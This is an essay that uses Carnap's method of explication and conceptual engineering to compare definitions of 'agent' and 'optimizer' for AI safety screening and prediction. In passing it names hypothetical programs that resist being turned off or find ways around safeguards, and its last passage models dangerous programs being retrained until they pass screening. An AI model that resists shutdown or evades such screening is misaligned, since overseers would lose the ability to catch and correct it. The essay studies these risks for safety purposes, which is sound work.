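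One of Carnap's examples is "fish", which once covered whales in everyday use. Biologists replaced it with a concept he called *piscis*, roughly "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate". Because whales breathe air and suckle their young, excluding them lets biologists say much more about all the members of the class. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, points out that *piscis* could be just as vague as "fish" and still be the better concept for biology. He therefore relaxes Carnap's second criterion, requiring only that the new concept be no vaguer than the old.

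Carnap's other example is replacing "warmer" with temperature. Tap water at 25 °C feels warm to a hand that has been in snow and cold to a hand that has been in a hot bath, but a thermometer gives the same reading either way. Temperature also appears in precise laws. For instance, heating a sealed, rigid tank of gas from 20 to 40 °C raises the pressure by about 7 per cent, and no such law holds for how warm the tank feels.

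The criteria are rather vague. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* notes that anyone can turn one law into endlessly many by trivial rewording, so counting laws doesn't measure fruitfulness. Similarity can't just mean that the old and new concepts cover the same things. Mathematicians have used two different sets to define the number two, and at most one of them could really be the number two, yet both work equally well in arithmetic. Brun concludes that a new concept is similar enough if it can replace the old one in the contexts that matter.

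### Whether explication changes the subject

In 1963 the philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that replacing an ordinary concept with a scientific one changes the subject and leaves the philosophical problem about the ordinary concept unsolved. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart.

*On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder 2018) illustrates the objection with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. The plate can't be both, and there seems to be no reason to favor one person's judgment over the other's, so it seems to be neither. Someone who talks only about temperature avoids this puzzle, because a thermometer can show that Jessica or Luke is mistaken. But that person hasn't explained what was wrong with the argument about warmth, or why it seemed right.

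Carnap replied to Strawson that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, and that nobody criticizes a bacteriologist for using a special instrument instead to cut thin slices. In *Explication Defended*, Maher (2007) thinks this reply fails because the bacteriologist has no problem about the pocketknife to solve, whereas Strawson's philosopher wants to know how to use ordinary language properly.

Maher replies that a new concept can help with questions about the old one in three ways. First, trying to state a question exactly may show that it was incomplete. In his example, whether seeing something that is both F and G makes "all F are G" more probable depends on what the observer already knows. Suppose she knows she is in one of two forests, each with a million other birds. One has 100 crows, all black, and the other has 1,000 black crows and a white one. A bird picked at random is about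 ten times as likely to be a black crow in the second forest, so seeing a black crow is evidence *against* "all crows here are black". Similarly, applying Kenton and colleagues' definition to a thermostat shows that the question "Is it an agent?" didn't specify whether the thermostat's designers count as part of it.

Second, if the new concept has matched the old one in other cases, we have some reason to expect it to match in this one. Third, we can translate a proof about the new concept back into ordinary words and check whether it is still convincing.

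Pinder points out that all this requires people to keep using the old concept alongside the new one, while Strawson's charge of changing the subject was against replacing the old one outright. Strawson also accepted that a closely similar concept could help, though he thought most of the help would come from explaining how it relates to the ordinary one.

Brun answers that we should settle in advance which uses of the old concept the new one must preserve. The botanical concept of a berry, for example, excludes strawberries and includes bananas and aubergines. Adopting it would change the subject for a cook but not for a botanist. Brun accepts that explication is the wrong method when someone wants to understand the ordinary concept itself. So a philosopher who asks what people mean when they call each other agents can fairly object that Flint's definition is about something else, but Filan's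 engineers can't, because they want to know what a program will do.

### Asking what a concept is for

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* notes that philosophers now often discuss explication under the heading of *conceptual engineering*, the deliberate design of concepts. Sally Haslanger gave the best-known political example in *Gender and Race* (2000). She asked what concept of "woman" would be most useful in the fight against injustice, rather than what people mean by the word. She proposed defining women, roughly, as people whom a society subordinates because it takes them to be female. This definition leaves out any female person who isn't subordinated, but Haslanger argued that this would be a serious fault only if it conflicted with her aims for the concept.

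In *Fixing Language* (2018), Herman Cappelen doubts that people have much control over what words mean, because meanings depend on past usage and many other things that nobody directs. He still thinks people should keep trying to improve them. Such attempts sometimes succeed. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, is nearly round because of its own gravity, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto, and astronomers accepted it because they defer to the union.

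Nobody has that kind of authority over "agent". *Validity Is What You Need* (Benthall and Clark, 2025) observes that companies now call software a "multi-agent system" when it splits a job among several calls to a language model, although splitting the job needn't change the software's goal. A new term avoids part of the problem. Hubinger and colleagues' term "mesa-optimizer" had no everyday meaning, but the word "optimizer" within it did.

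An argument about a word can still matter. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell (2013) discuss two people who argue about whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. They may agree about every race he ran and disagree only about how to use "athlete", but the choice affects which achievements people honour. Similarly, if a law required an audit of every AI agent, classifying a scheduled backup program as an agent would mean paying to audit it.

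In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers proposes testing whether a dispute is only about a word by banning the word. The two sides then look for another sentence that they disagree about and that was part of the original dispute. If they can't find one, the dispute was probably verbal.

Flint counts a ball in a valley as part of an optimizing system, while Hubinger and colleagues don't count it as an optimizer. Without any form of the word "optimize", both sides would say that the ball rolls back after a kick and that nothing in the valley compares options, so they would have nothing left to disagree about. But Flint and Filan could continue their argument about the liver without the word, because Filan thinks engineers need a way to identify which part of a system is working towards a result, and Flint doubts that there is always such a part to find.

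The test must also ban near-synonyms such as "goal" and "trying", or people will use them to continue the same verbal dispute. But if it bans all of them, the two sides may have no words left to express a real disagreement. Chalmers accepts that some concepts may be too basic to put in other words.

### Comparing definitions for two jobs

Brun turns explication into a procedure with four steps: stating what the concept is for, listing the conditions it has to meet, introducing it, and checking it against the list. He illustrates this with the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, on which one mineral is harder than another if it can visibly scratch the other. Some minerals are easier to scratch in one direction than in another. Brun considers this a minor flaw because the scale is for identifying minerals, and for that purpose it matters more that the test is quick and applies to every mineral.

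We can use the same procedure to compare three definitions from the earlier debates, which are based on convergence (Flint), internal search (Hubinger and colleagues), and whether a system would adapt (Kenton and colleagues).

Suppose we first want a definition for recognizing risky programs before they run. A definition is useful for this if a reviewer who has only the code can use it to stop programs that would pursue a harmful target, without stopping many others. The table applies the definitions to six programs, assuming that training is finished and isn't part of the program.

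| Program | Should the reviewer stop it? | Convergence | Internal search | Would it adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that learned to seek red things instead of doors | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Network that heads for the nearest key, needed or not | yes | yes | no | no |
| Solver that also resists being turned off | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ordinary solver that tries many candidates | no | yes | yes | no |
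| Thermostat program | no | yes | no | no |
| Thermostat program that learns which setting warms the room | no | yes | yes | yes |

Under the convergence definition, the reviewer would stop all six programs, so the definition is useful to the reviewer only for ranking them by robustness. It also leaves out learning, which is one reason the planner and the simple thermostat get the same verdict. The internal search definition classifies three programs correctly and the adaptation definition classifies four, but both miss the key-seeking network.

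The second job is to predict what a system will do after something changes. A definition does this well if knowing whether a system meets it improves predictions, and the best definition depends on the kind of change. If someone opens a window in a heated room, convergence correctly predicts a return to the target temperature. If someone swaps the heater for a cooler, an observer has to know that the thermostat won't adapt to predict that the room will get colder. Adaptation also predicts the bakery's price cut, provided the observer knows that the bakery wants profit. Internal search predicts little by itself and can mislead, as it does for the chess network that found winning moves and then discarded them.

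The next table shows each definition's score from 0 to 3 on each of Carnap's criteria. The first number in each cell is the score for screening programs, and the second is the score for prediction. The scores are rough judgements, and another tester could reasonably change several of them by a point.

| Criterion | Convergence | Internal search | Would it adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |
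| Exactness | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Fruitfulness | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Simplicity | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Total | 7, 9 | 7, 6 | 7, 8 |

The similarity scores for screening are based on the six programs, because Brun's conditions of similarity include giving the expected verdicts on examples. The scores for prediction are based on whether a definition covers the people, animals and firms whose behaviour we already predict from their goals. The adaptation definition covers nearly all of them. The convergence definition excludes a player who tries hard against a champion but always loses, and the internal search definition excludes animals that act on fixed rules.

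Internal search scores low on exactness because people disagree about what "explicitly represented" means. The other two definitions are more exact once the tester has chosen a frame. Adaptation is the least simple because it needs a diagram with separate variables for events and for the mechanisms behind them.

The totals are a poor guide. All three definitions tie for screening, and convergence has the highest total for prediction only because of its simplicity score. If simplicity only breaks ties, as Carnap intended, adaptation comes first for both jobs, with 6 points for screening and 7 for prediction. Brun says there is no exact rule for weighing the criteria against each other.

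He also allows some conditions to be absolute, and the screening job has one, which is that the reviewer must be able to reach a verdict without running the program. Of the three definitions, only internal search is directly about what the code contains, and researchers have so far needed long studies to find search in small game-playing networks. So none of the three does this job well yet. A reviewer might look for search first and then test the remaining programs for adaptation in a simulator, but this breaks the condition against running them and could still miss the key-seeking network.

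### One concept or several

Some researchers accept several concepts of agency because the best definition can depend on its purpose. Adlam and colleagues allow that different fields may need different concepts. They mention the biologist Michael Levin's suggestion that even a memory can count as an agent, since a traumatic memory can persist despite a person's efforts to suppress it. They find this illuminating for biology but useless for their own question about deliberation.

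Benthall and Clark, both affiliated with Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, compare definitions from several fields. In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person. In AI textbooks, an agent senses its surroundings and acts to achieve specified goals. Benthall and Clark define "agentic AI" as a way of delivering software that carries out multi-step tasks inside a business. This definition excludes a robot that explores the deep sea by itself, however cleverly it adapts. That would be a strange result in biology or philosophy, but it may suit a company deciding what to buy.

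Concepts of agency can't all be merged, because an agent in the legal sense is supposed to serve someone else's goals, while *A Matter of Time* requires an agent's most basic goal to be its own.

Foster defends his concept of an agent by pointing to the problems it makes visible. An operating system can limit how much memory a program uses, but it cannot represent whether the program's goal is worth the resources it uses. Engineers who think in terms of agents can ask for a budget tied to the goal. He expects this concept to coexist with the older idea of a running program, much as databases have both files and transactions.

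Keeping concepts apart can also prevent bad arguments. Carnap distinguished two senses of "the evidence confirms the hypothesis". The evidence may make the hypothesis probable, or only more probable than before. A test result that raises the probability of a disease from 1 to 10 per cent confirms the diagnosis only in the second sense. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this happens because some of the principles are about one sense and some are about the other.

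The word "optimizer" can lead to the same mistake. A ball in a valley is an optimizer in Flint's sense, and an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense may find a way around a safeguard. Someone who uses one word for both could conclude that the ball may do the same.

The best argument for looking for a single right concept comes from Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). He argues that a rough measure may work well until people start optimizing for it, while the right formalization keeps working even then. One of his examples is *mutual information*, Shannon's measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose a secret number is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a device leaks its square. The correlation between the secret and the leak is exactly zero, so an engineer who redesigned devices until the correlation disappeared would accept this one. But anyone who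 sees a leaked 0 knows the secret. The mutual information is 0.92 bits, and it can reach zero only if the leak reveals nothing about the secret.

Wentworth's argument applies within a single job, where it sets a higher standard for a definition than agreement with a list of cases. No one has shown that any current definition of "agent" or "optimizer" meets that standard. The argument doesn't show that lawyers, biologists and engineers need the same concept of agency.

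### What counterexamples are for

When people choose a definition for its usefulness, a counterexample shows where the new concept departs from the old one, and they have to decide whether the departure matters for their purpose. In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether whale oil was fish oil, because the state required inspectors to check fish oil and charge a fee (D. Graham Burnett, *Trying Leviathan*, 2007). A leading naturalist told the jury that whales aren't fish, but the jury still found that the oil was fish oil. Whales are a counterexample to *piscis* as an account of what those jurors meant by "fish", but that is no reason for a biologist to give up *piscis*.

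Some definitions depart too far from a term's ordinary meaning to serve any relevant purpose. Brun, for example, counts a definition of hardness as a failure if it classifies diamonds as soft, whatever its other merits.

The bottle cap hardly matters to someone reviewing programs, because it isn't a program. The thermostat that learns would lead to an unnecessary inspection. The key-seeking network is the most serious counterexample, because it would pass the review and could then do harm.

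How serious it is also depends on what developers do with the programs that fail. Suppose the screening rule that caught 19 of 20 dangerous programs, and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the harmless ones, was based on one of these definitions. Suppose also that the developers retrain each of the 19 until it passes. If nine in ten retrained versions are still dangerous and the rule is as accurate as before, about a third of the 19 will be dangerous when they pass. In total, roughly 7 dangerous programs then get through instead of 1, and all of them are counterexamples to the definition.
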